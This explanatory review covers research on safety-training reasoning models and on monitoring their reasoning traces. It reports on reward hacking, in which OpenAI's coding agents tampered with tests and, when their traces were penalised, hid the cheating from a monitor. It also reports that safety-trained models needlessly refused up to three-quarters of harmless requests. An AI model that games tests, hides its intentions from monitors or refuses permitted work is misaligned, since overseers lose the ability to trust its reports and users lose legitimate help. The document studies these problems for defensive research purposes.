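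Jiang and colleagues report that SafeChain made two models safer and preserved their performance on six tests of mathematics and programming. The results for s1.1-32B contradict the claim about performance, at least for that model. Jiang and colleagues also tried changing the reasoning trace without any training. The safest option was to force the model to begin with an empty trace, which gives up the benefit of having a reasoning model.

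*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer examples and filtered them much more strictly. The researchers gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and cut them to 40,961 by removing near-duplicates. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, each with its own written policy. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with the relevant policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of categories and sources. Across five models that had learned from R1's outputs, they report that safety improved by an average of 40% and reasoning ability fell by an average of 1.1%.

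*SafeKey* (2025) focuses on one sentence in the reasoning trace. A trace usually begins by restating the request, and the next sentence tends to show how the model will respond. The model will probably answer if it starts listing the knowledge it needs, and will probably consider safety if it writes "Hmm, this is concerning". Mao and colleagues describe training that hides the original request and makes the model predict this key sentence from its own restatement, which should weaken the effect of any disguise in the request. A second part of the training strengthens signs of danger in the model's activations, at both the request and the restatement.

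### Correcting only the steps that fail

SafeChain and STAR-1 supply complete traces by another model. Chain-of-Guardrail, the method that Mao and colleagues propose, starts from a trace that the target model wrote itself and changes the part that went wrong. The researchers collected 15,000 harmful requests and had the model respond to each. They divided every trace into three stages,

c(x) = [d(x), a(x), p(x)]

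where x is the request, d is the passage in which the model notices a risk, a is its analysis of the risk, and p is its decision about how to respond. A classifier then checks for a self-jailbreak and identifies its type, such as recasting the user's intent as benign. The correction depends on the type.

In the rewriting variant, which the paper calls Safety Recomposition, the model receives its own a and p with an instruction suited to the fault, and rewrites both to be safer. The new trace keeps the original d, and with it the model's first recognition of the danger. The model then writes a new response from the corrected trace and is trained on every token of the result.

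The self-check variant, Safety Backtrack, leaves the faulty stages where they are. The model adds a passage at the end of the trace that goes back over the failure and corrects it, then writes a new response. Training minimises

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t in T

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the output, and π is the probability the model gives that token, given the request and all earlier tokens. The set T contains only the tokens of the self-check and the response. The faulty reasoning is among the earlier tokens, so the model reads it, but no term in the sum rewards the model for writing it.

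The letting agency could do this with the trace about Eastfield. It would leave in the sentence about late payers and add, "Her area doesn't show how she pays, so I should go back to her income and references." It would then train the assistant only on that addition and the new decision.

Leaving the faulty steps out of the loss greatly reduced harmful answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the whole trace instead, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4%. On a set of requests that another language model had disguised, they rose from 26.8% to 59.8%. The untrained model's rates were higher still, at 38.8% and 81.7%.

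The next table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. Average harm is the mean success rate of harmful requests on five safety tests. The reasoning score is the mean accuracy on GPQA, AIME 2024, MATH500 and HumanEval.

| Training | Average harm (%) | Average reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.81 | 85.77 |
| SafeChain | 38.81 | 77.19 |
| STAR-1 | 14.88 | 76.95 |
| SafeKey | 9.61 | 75.00 |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, rewriting | 6.13 | 84.91 |
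| Chain-of-Guardrail, self-check | 9.88 | 83.57 |

Rewriting gave the lowest harm and the smallest drop in accuracy, 0.86 points. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8.58 points and barely changed average harm, which rose slightly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. SafePath trains the model to begin each reasoning trace with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first. It did worse than either version of Chain-of-Guardrail, with an average harm of 28.24% and a reasoning score of 72.65%.

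Two of these rows may contain an error. SafeChain and SafeKey have identical scores on GPQA (54.30%) and on AIME (71.70%), although they are separate models trained in different ways. That could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems at least as likely, so it's worth checking later versions of the paper for a correction before relying on those rows. The conclusion that SafeChain reduces accuracy doesn't depend on them, because it also lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by more than five points each, and their rows don't have this problem.

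Chain-of-Guardrail's advantage over SafeKey is in accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, SafeKey had lower average harm than either Chain-of-Guardrail variant (9.40% against about 11.5%), and it was safer on the disguised requests at every model size. But it lowered the 8B model's reasoning score by 7.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the self-check variant and 1.4 for the rewriting variant.

Mao and colleagues say the loss in accuracy is small because their method leaves the model's reasoning habits alone. Trace lengths give mixed support for this explanation. On GPQA, rewriting shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 31% and STAR-1 shortened them by 54%, yet the STAR-1 model was exactly as accurate as the untrained model. The lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could also explain some of the result, since it was a fifth of the one used for STAR-1.

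The harm scores are based on the models' answers, so training changed what the models did, not just how their reasons read. The effect on the traces is less clear. A model trained on self-checks could still write a full justification for helping with a crime before correcting itself, which would be a leak, and Mao and colleagues don't report how harmful the new traces are. They also don't report over-refusal, which is a more serious gap because the requests they collected for training were all harmful.

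### Does a borrowed style cause the loss?

Most safety datasets contain another model's writing. Training on them may therefore pull a model away from its own way of reasoning as well as towards safety. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having the target model rewrite the dataset before training on it. For each borrowed trace r, the model receives the trace with an instruction to express the reasoning in its own words:

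r̃ ~ p(r̃ | r, instruction)

The method rewrites the answer in the same way. If a rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens, or contains comments on the task instead of the rewritten text, the method keeps the original text.

The researchers tried this with s1.1-7B on three datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The traces in R1-ACT all follow the same three steps of understanding the request, assessing its harm and working out a response. Before safety training, the model's average accuracy was 57.8%, and 38.3% of its answers to harmful requests were safe.

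| Dataset | Accuracy, original traces (%) | Accuracy, rewritten traces (%) | Safe answers, original traces (%) | Safe answers, rewritten traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal, more than half for R1-ACT and only 3.4 points for STAR-1. Even the best version lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. On s1.1-32B, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original refusals and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones. But training on the rewritten refusals produced fewer safe answers on WildJailbreak (82.0%) than training on the originals (91.6%).

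Xie and colleagues also compared each trained model's solutions to MATH500 problems with the untrained model's. As they added unrewritten refusals, the solutions became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they fixed the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has stopped working through problems will write solutions unlike its old ones and get them wrong, whatever made it stop. The two series also appear to share a condition, 600 examples with none rewritten, but accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If the condition is the same, results can vary a good deal from run to run.

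Rewriting may have helped partly by making the training data more varied. It helped most on DirectRefusal, which repeats a short formula, and R1-ACT, which repeats a structure. STAR-1's long traces had little repetition to remove. A fairer test would compare the model's own rewrite with an equally varied rewrite by a different model.

The cost of STAR-1 has also differed widely between models, even though the 1,000 examples were the same.

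| Model trained on STAR-1 | Source | Average accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Wang, Tu and colleagues | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Wang, Tu and colleagues | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mao and colleagues | 81.3 → 79.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mao and colleagues | 85.8 → 77.0 |
| s1.1-7B | Xie and colleagues | 57.8 → 40.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces in STAR-1, and the first two models had already learned from R1's outputs, so their small losses fit the idea about style. Qwen3-8B's small loss fits it less well. The largest loss came with a learning rate five times as high as in the other four cases, and the studies used different accuracy tests. Gentler training, such as a lower learning rate, is probably worth trying before rewriting a dataset to reduce the accuracy loss.

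Xie and colleagues also repeated the training at the lower learning rate with QLoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With rewritten refusals, safe answers rose to 98.7% and average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training. But in the comparison run on the original refusals, all three safety scores were identical to the untrained model's, so the training seems to have had almost no effect there. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its results. A different approach, *SAVeR²*, first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then trains it on examples of moderate difficulty, using several rewards for verifiable results.

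### Refusing too much

Xie and colleagues are among the few who measured over-refusal. Before training on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless requests in XSTest. Afterward it answered only about half. The trained models relied heavily on stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question".

R1-ACT did better, answering 81.2% of harmless requests, and its training data include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When the researchers trained the model on just ten of R1-ACT's harmful examples, it answered only 43.8% of harmless requests. When trained on ten examples from STAR-1, the model responded safely to 98.2% of harmful requests but answered only 30.2% of harmless ones. A model can apparently learn to refuse from a handful of examples, but it seems to need harmless examples too, like those in ReSA, to learn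 when not to refuse.

Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for the rewritten datasets, so it is unclear whether rewriting restored some willingness to answer or only the ability to do mathematics.

### When written reasons lower accuracy

Teaching a model to write reasons before it decides, as these methods all assume we should, doesn't always help, even on topics unrelated to safety. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks in two ways. One version learned to give only the answer. The other learned to write a rationale first, using only GPT-3.5 rationales that led to the correct answer.

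Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks when the model learned to write rationales, but it rose by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four mathematics tasks, so the average effect hides large differences between tasks. The gains were largest on hard tasks and the losses were largest on easy ones. The researchers' fitted line suggests that a model that already scores above about 84% without rationales will tend to lose accuracy when it learns to write rationales before answering. This assumes that the line slopes downward, as their plot implies, although the printed equation has a plus sign.

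To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with blank placeholders of the same length. The loss disappeared, so the content of the rationales had caused it, not the extra text. They also examined 100 questions that only the model with rationales got wrong. In 98 of them, the model followed its own bad reasoning to the wrong answer. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, sensible but beside the point in 18, and only a restatement of the question in 23. In the other two, the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

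The model is old, and none of the tasks involved refusing a request. Still, recognising a plainly harmful request may be an easy task in this sense. The models in *Self-Jailbreaking* could label such requests correctly, but their reasoning still led them to answer many of them. Teaching a model to write a long analysis before every refusal could give it more chances to make a mistake. Written reasons should be most useful for requests that are hard to classify, such as a harmless question about a dangerous subject.

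### Reasoning towards a known answer

A corrected trace has another possible weakness, which is that its writer knows how it should end. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this outside safety. Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning in between, so they ask a model to write a trace that connects the two. The writer produces the trace R from both the question Q and the answer A:

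R ~ p(R | Q, A)

A student model then trains on these traces, but in use it has to write R from Q alone. If the writer of the traces was justifying an answer instead of working it out, the student may learn to sound certain without learning how to search for an answer.

Peng and colleagues measured the answer's influence in three ways. The first counts distinctive words that the trace shares with the answer. The second compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

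influence = average over t of [H(Q, R up to t) − H(Q, A, R up to t)]

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, given the text in brackets. A large value means seeing the answer determined much of what the model would write. The third measure is how much easier the answer is to predict given the finished trace.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to keep the answer out of its reasoning. The researchers used the instruction "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end", and a more forceful version. Their own remedy has the model write a neutral outline first. Each step has a label, such as planning, inference or evaluation, and a short description that contains no results, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from the outline, though it can still see the answer. The table gives scores on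 the researchers' own scale, where lower means less influence.

| How the model wrote the trace | Shared words | Influence during writing | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Neutral outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction strengthened the answer's influence during writing, while the other two measures fell slightly. The outline lowered all three. Peng and colleagues compare the effect of the instruction to telling people not to think of a white bear, which makes them think of one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the measure shows that the answer narrowed the model's choices but not why.

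Peng and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on traces for 100,000 general questions and tested it on AIME 2025. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 33.3% with ordinary traces, 35.0% when the writer of the traces was told to hide the answer, 40.0% when the traces were written from outlines, and 44.2% when the writer had first learned to use outlines. The researchers say one reason for the fall is that the training questions contained little mathematics of the kind tested.

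None of this was safety training, yet the accuracy loss was larger than most of the safety taxes above. Some of what researchers call the safety tax may therefore come from training a reasoning model on any narrow set of traces it didn't generate.

Rewritten safety traces have the same problem, because the model writing them already knows how they should end. Chain-of-Guardrail gives the model a description of the excuse that made its first trace unsafe, which makes clear that the new version should end safely. STAR-1 gives the model writing its traces the relevant policy. A model in use has no such help and must work out for itself whether a request is harmful. If it was trained only on traces that lead to refusal, it may reason the same way about harmless requests. This could explain the over-refusal seen after STAR-1 training, but a simpler explanation is that the dataset contains too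 few harmless requests. Nobody has yet measured how knowing the answer affects safety traces.

Until someone does, developers have reason to prefer traces written without the outcome. On a smaller set of questions, Peng and colleagues found that a student model trained on traces written without the answer scored slightly higher on a test of open-ended questions than one trained on ordinary traces written with it (45.2 against 44.0). Choosing the best of three such traces raised the score to 46.7, and outlines raised it to 48.2. SafeChain's traces were also written without the outcome, but the selection kept only requests that the model always handled safely. A better selection would keep requests on which the model sometimes fails and use its successful attempts.

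The letting agency faces the same choice when it corrects its old files. It could tell the writer to accept the Eastfield applicant and not to mention that the decision was already made. The new traces might never name Eastfield or reveal the result early, but they would still teach the assistant to defend an acceptance. Giving the writer an outline such as "compare income with rent, check the references, check past payments, decide" would reveal less about the result. The agency can also use this outline for applicants it should reject, and the assistant needs to learn from their files too.

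## What happens when the reasoning itself is scored during training?

In safety experiments that scored the reasoning trace as well as the answer during training, models gave safe answers to nearly all harmful requests in standard tests, and their traces became much safer. In OpenAI's coding agents, a penalty on the trace reduced cheating but taught the agents to hide almost all the cheating that remained. The results probably differ because cheating could still earn the coding agents a high reward, while a harmful answer lowered the reward in the safety experiments. But the safety experiments didn't test for concealment, and their models refused many harmless requests.

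### How the score enters the reward

The safety methods below use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares the rewards of several outputs that the model wrote for the same request:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for output i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes every token in output i, in both the trace and the answer, more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

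The reasoning trace counts towards the reward when a judge model scores it. In *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gives 0.5 for a trace without harmful content and 0.5 for a safe answer. An output scores 0 if its trace doesn't analyse the request at all. The table shows the result for a group with one output of each kind.

| Output | Score for trace | Score for answer | Reward | Aᵢ |
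|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless trace, refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Harmful trace, refusal (a leak) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless-looking trace, harmful answer (an escape) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful trace, harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The leak and the escape earn the same reward, although only the escape gives the user a harmful answer. In this group, training doesn't change how likely either one is. Once most outputs are refusals with harmless traces, the mean reward rises, and both count as failures because they score below it.

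Training on corrected traces makes a model more likely to produce the specific text someone supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from text it wrote itself. This avoids teaching it someone else's style, but it may settle on any wording that satisfies the judge, including wording the developer didn't foresee.

### Four rewards for safe reasoning

A single score can't show which part of the model's output was at fault, so *SAVeR²* uses four scores, each from 0 to 1, and adds them with equal weight.

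| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment | The trace identifies the risks in the request without exploring how to carry out the harm |
| Harmlessness | Neither the trace nor the answer contains harmful content |
| Agreement | The answer follows from the trace, adds no important new reasons and acts on the trace's decision |
| Usefulness | The answer refuses clearly and offers safe advice |

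GPT-4o gives the scores, using notes another model wrote for each request, such as a list of the risks the trace should mention. These notes reduced GPT-4o's average error against human scores from 0.158 to 0.101. GPT-4o agreed with people on 90% to 94% of a sample of outputs, depending on the reward.

The initial fine-tuning on safety reasoning uses only 100 examples. The reinforcement learning uses requests of moderate difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive the same reward. These requests are mixed with ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects.

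The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Beyond Safe Answer is a test that scores traces and answers separately. The middle row shows ordinary GRPO with one overall safety score.

| Training | Safe answers, StrongREJECT (%) | Safe answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Safe answers, Beyond Safe Answer (%) | Trace score, Beyond Safe Answer (%) | Average reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
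| None | 50.2 | 53.2 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 65.5 |
| One overall score | 93.2 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 61.8 |
| Four rewards (SAVeR²) | 99.6 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 77.9 | 64.8 |

Both kinds of training made the answers much safer, so they changed much more than the wording of the traces. But the four rewards had little advantage over the single score on two of the three answer measures. Their largest advantage was in the trace score, which rose about 50 points more than it did with the single score. Part of this improvement may come from learning what a test like Beyond Safe Answer measures, because the training teaches the model to name risks and the test measures awareness of risks. The exact trace score is also uncertain, because the model's published combined score fits a trace score of about 73% better than one of 77.9%.

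Removing the safety-assessment reward lowered the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 89.6%, and removing the harmlessness reward lowered it to 66.4%. Scoring the trace therefore seems to have made answers safer within this method, though ordinary GRPO did at least as well on the same test without the separate scores.

When the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B gave the scores, the trained model answered safely 97% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 60% for Qwen2.5-7B itself, so the trained model didn't simply copy its judge. A different model, Llama Guard, judged the answers in that test, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned to get high scores from the judge used in training.

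With the same method, the trace score of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. The answers had less room to improve than the traces because most were already safe on this test.

These safety figures came with a high rate of needless refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.7% before training. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training, with rewards for recognising them as harmless and answering them, the rate fell to 22.3%, and safe answers on WildJailbreak fell slightly, to 95.6%. The reasoning scores in the table appear to come from the version that refused nearly half the harmless requests, so they don't show how well the less cautious version reasons.

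### Protecting reasoning with gradient projection

To prevent the safety tax, SAVeR² adjusts the gradient behind each safety update. A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If gₛ is the safety gradient and gᵣ the reasoning gradient, the two conflict when their inner product is negative, because a step that improves safety then makes reasoning worse. The method replaces gₛ with

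g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

This is the closest gradient to the original that doesn't conflict with gᵣ. If there was no conflict, the formula leaves gₛ unchanged.

Take a model with only two weights, a safety gradient of (1, −2) and a reasoning gradient of (0, 1). The safety step would lower the first weight and raise the second, but raising the second makes reasoning worse. The inner product is

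1 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2

The squared length of gᵣ is 1, so the corrected gradient is

(1, −2) − (−2)(0, 1) = (1, 0)

The new step lowers the first weight and doesn't change the second. It also loses much of the intended safety improvement, because the gradient's length falls from about 2.24 to 1.

To preserve more of the safety update, the method discards the reasoning examples that conflict with it most and calculates gᵣ from the rest, but this weakens the protection. Suppose the batch contains a second reasoning example with the gradient (1, 0), which doesn't conflict with the safety gradient. If the method keeps only that example, the safety gradient stays at (1, −2), and the step harms the first example as much as it would have without the correction.

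The guarantee is also only first-order, which means that it relies on the slope of the loss at the current weights. Let the reasoning loss be w₂ + 5w₁², with both weights at 0. Its gradient there is (0, 1), as in the example. A step of size 0.1 along the corrected gradient moves w₁ to −0.1, and the loss rises by 0.05 although the slope predicted no change. The paper limits the total rise over many steps by

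(L / 2) Σ ηₜ² ‖dₜ‖²

where ηₜ is the size of step t, dₜ is the combined safety and reasoning update, and L limits how quickly the slope can change. In the example L is 10 and the safety update has length 1, so the limit for one step is exactly 0.05. Smaller steps reduce the limit, but L is very hard to know for a network with billions of weights. In practice, gradients also come from small batches, and many optimisers rescale the step for each weight, which can bring back some of the conflict.

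The measured benefit of the projection was small. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH500 with it and 90.6% without it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 33.7% with the projection and 32.5% without it. Both LiveCodeBench scores were below the untrained model's 39.8%. Even the higher one was six points lower, which means the model solved about ten fewer of the 166 problems. With the projection, its average over five tests fell by 0.7 points because other scores rose. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models improved slightly on average.

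### High rewards and needless refusals

A model can earn a nearly perfect safety reward by learning a rule that works only on its training requests. Liu and colleagues observed this during ordinary GRPO training. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model came to associate refusal with the chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Between steps 40 and 100, with the reward already close to its maximum, the model refused more and more harmless requests that contained sensitive words. After that, the outputs received such similar scores that they provided little signal for further training.

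Their remedy starts by masking each token in a harmful request and measuring how much the refusal's probability changes. This feature attribution identifies the words that influence the refusal most. Earlier methods put such attributions into a training penalty, but here GPT-4o uses the words to write a harmless request. In one example, it turned words from a request about insider trading into a question about presenting unpublished economic research. Training then rewards the model for recognising that the new request is harmless and answering it.

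They train the model to produce the same safe output when it can't attend to the template. They do this only for outputs that the judge scored above 0.8, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat unsafe ones.

| Model and training | Safe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, before | 46.4 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 99.9 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
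| DeepSeek 7B, DeShortcut-Align | 97.1 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B, before | 60.9 | 3.0 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B, GRPO | 99.5 | 42.3 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek 14B, DeShortcut-Align | 95.0 | 20.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 70.8 | 12.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 99.6 | 34.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeShortcut-Align | 98.3 | 18.7 | 78.5 |

DeShortcut-Align scored a few points lower on safety than GRPO but refused about half to three-fifths fewer harmless requests. Most of this reduction came from the new harmless requests. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 70% of harmless requests. Even the best versions refused many more harmless requests than the untrained models did.

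The 14-billion-parameter model's gain in reasoning comes almost entirely from MMLU, where it scored 74.40%. Qwen3-4B has the same MMLU score after the same training, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. This paper also isn't independent support for *SAVeR²*, since the two share six authors. Both papers report identical scores for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model on four reasoning tests, but different safety scores.

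### When the task rewards cheating

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) examines a different kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI was training a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini to complete partly written programs. The model could view and edit files, and it had to make a set of automatic tests pass, but it could also do this by tampering with the tests.

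GPT-4o monitored the agent and caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning trace than when it could see only the agent's actions. The agent often openly stated in the trace that it planned to cheat. During training, it discovered two cheats that worked in nearly all its tasks. Each time, the developers fixed the faults that allowed the cheat, and the rate of cheating dropped sharply.

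In a separate experiment, OpenAI tested whether the monitor could prevent cheating directly. The researchers lowered an agent's reward whenever its trace triggered the monitor, and compared this agent with one trained without the penalty. The penalised agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating, so anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the agent had almost stopped cheating.

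OpenAI concludes that light training pressure on the trace can make models more capable and better behaved, but warns that developers will find it hard to tell when a model has started hiding its intentions. It therefore advises against strong pressure on the traces of frontier models. Developers can instead show users a summary of the trace, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss, which leaves the original available for monitoring.

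### Do the two sets of results conflict?

These findings are compatible because the penalties acted on different things under different incentives. The safety judges penalised dangerous content, and removing that from a trace is an improvement even if the answer stays the same. When a coding agent writes down its plan to tamper with a test, the text itself harms nobody and helps a monitor catch the tampering, so removing it is an improvement only if the agent also stops cheating.

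The task's own reward probably matters most. In a hypothetical version of the coding task, passing the tests earns 1 point and triggering the monitor loses 1 point. If an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 on average. Cheating openly in the trace earns 0, and cheating with a trace that the monitor accepts earns 1. The penalty makes open cheating worse than an honest attempt, but hidden cheating still scores highest. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, an escape earns 0.5 and a refusal with a harmless trace earns 1, so the model gains nothing by giving a harmful answer and hiding the reasoning behind it.

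The difference would shrink if the safety judge often missed harmful answers, because any it missed could earn full marks. It would also shrink if a developer added a reward that favoured compliance, such as high ratings from users who wanted the harmful answer.

The judges also differed in what they could read. In the penalty experiment, OpenAI deliberately gave the monitor only the trace, and says this made the concealed cheating in its published example possible. The safety judges scored the answer as well. Judging an answer is fairly easy when it is a refusal, but much harder when it is thousands of lines of code, where a judge may need the trace to find the fault at all. The agreement reward in *SAVeR²* gives some further protection, since an answer that departs from the trace loses points. But a judge reading both can tell only whether the answer follows from the stated reasons, not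 whether those reasons produced it.

The safety training was short. The smaller models in *SAVeR²* trained for up to 160 steps, and the largest for 500. DeShortcut-Align trained its 7-billion-parameter model on 620 requests, going through them twice. By contrast, OpenAI's agent trained long enough in the run without a penalty to find cheats that worked almost everywhere. A short run gives a model fewer chances to be rewarded for concealed behaviour that it rarely produces, so longer safety training could have different results.

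*SAVeR²* reports no test for concealment, and none of the nine additional research questions in *DeShortcut-Align* concerns it. Their results still limit how often a model could have given harmful answers after harmless-looking reasoning. Llama Guard rated 98.4% of the SAVeR² 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 250 WildJailbreak requests as safe, leaving only four that could have fit this pattern. By comparison, OpenAI's penalised agent kept cheating. The reinforcement-learning variant of ReSA made both the drafts and the final answers safer.

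These tests provide little evidence about behaviour other than answering harmful requests. SAVeR² also trained the model on programming problems, rewarding it for code that passed its tests. The safety judge didn't score the traces on those problems, but a habit of writing acceptable reasons could still carry over to them. The paper doesn't report how openly the model reasoned about its code after training.

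The letting agency could create either situation. If its old records are biased against Eastfield, rewarding the assistant for predicting them while penalising any mention of the area would encourage it to use the area without saying so. Correcting the records would remove the incentive both to be biased and to hide it.

### Measuring what a monitor can still detect

To know whether training has made traces less informative, developers need to measure how informative they are. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour that matter to the developer, such as whether the agent cheated or relied on a hint. The measure depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a better monitor can get more from the same trace. OpenAI used 13 evaluations of three kinds.

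| Kind of evaluation | What the monitor must detect |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Why behaviour changed after the researchers altered something, such as adding a hint |
| Process | Which of a few possible solution methods the model used |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a property that researchers can check separately, such as cheating on a test |

OpenAI plots the results with a score called G-mean². The monitor catches some share of the cases that have the property and clears some share of those that don't, and the score is usually defined as the product of these two shares. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no honest work.

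In almost every setting, reading the trace worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Most frontier models were fairly monitorable, but results were very poor on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

OpenAI also found that monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement-learning runs and rose in the early steps. This is consistent with the coding experiment, because OpenAI says it treats the trace as a private space where the model isn't punished for what it thinks, so these runs mainly tested the effect of rewarding results. Even a penalty on outputs alone can alter the trace, since a model may learn to avoid reasoning that tends to lead to a low reward. Two runs can't rule out such an effect in longer training, and the tests only covered models up to GPT-5 Thinking.

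Developers may be able to avoid some loss of monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model could come close to a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. The longer reasoning takes more computation, and there is a small loss of ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Another option is to question the model after it has answered. OpenAI kept the original trace and answer in the conversation and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint. Giving the monitor the new answer improved its performance, and adding the new reasoning trace improved it more. The models' answers apparently revealed less than the reasoning that preceded them, much as Hao and colleagues found when they asked models why an item was missing from a list. A penalty on the trace could therefore damage the more informative source.

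Developers differ on whether to score reasoning traces during training. OpenAI advises against putting strong pressure on the traces of frontier models, while *SAVeR²*, a paper with contributors from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, scored traces when training a model as large as DeepSeek-R1. A developer can also use a monitor without adding its score to the reward, as OpenAI did when it fixed the faults in its coding tasks. The monitor's flags then show the developer which behaviour the task is rewarding by mistake, and the model gains nothing by writing a trace that avoids being flagged.

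## How can a test tell safer behaviour from cleaner wording?

A test has to score the reasoning trace and the answer separately, and compare the constraint with an edit that changes only the wording. If it scores only traces, a filter that leaves every harmful answer in place can beat a method that prevents most of them. The judge also needs testing, because some widely used safety judges rate a harmful answer as safe if it opens with an apology. The usual problem sets are also too small to detect a drop in accuracy of one or two points.

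### Four versions of each output

The basic design takes one set of harmful requests and produces four versions of each output.

| Version | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Original | Original |
| Neutral rewrite | Same reasons in other words, as long as the corrected trace | New |
| Constraint, answer kept | Corrected | Original |
| Constraint, answer regenerated | Corrected | New |

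When the answer stays the same, the constraint can only have changed the wording. To measure its effect on behaviour, the tester compares the model's new answers after corrected traces with those after neutral rewrites. In both cases the model reads an edited trace and answers again, but only the correction removes the harmful reasoning. At the letting agency, a neutral rewrite would reword the claim about late payers in Eastfield without removing it. The two edited traces should be the same length because a judge may find less to object to in a shorter text.

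Comparing the new answers with the original ones would overstate the constraint's effect, because a model may answer the same request differently on a second try. Suppose a developer regenerates only the 140 answers that a guard flagged, and the model has a 70% chance of answering each of those requests harmfully again. About 42 of the answers would become safe without any correction. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. When measured again, an unchanged model seemed to have learned to solve seven competition problems that it had never solved before, but it had solved each one in only one of 128 attempts.

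A training method produces a new model that writes its own answers, so a test cannot hold the original answers fixed. A suitable control is a second model trained on neutral rewrites of the original outputs.

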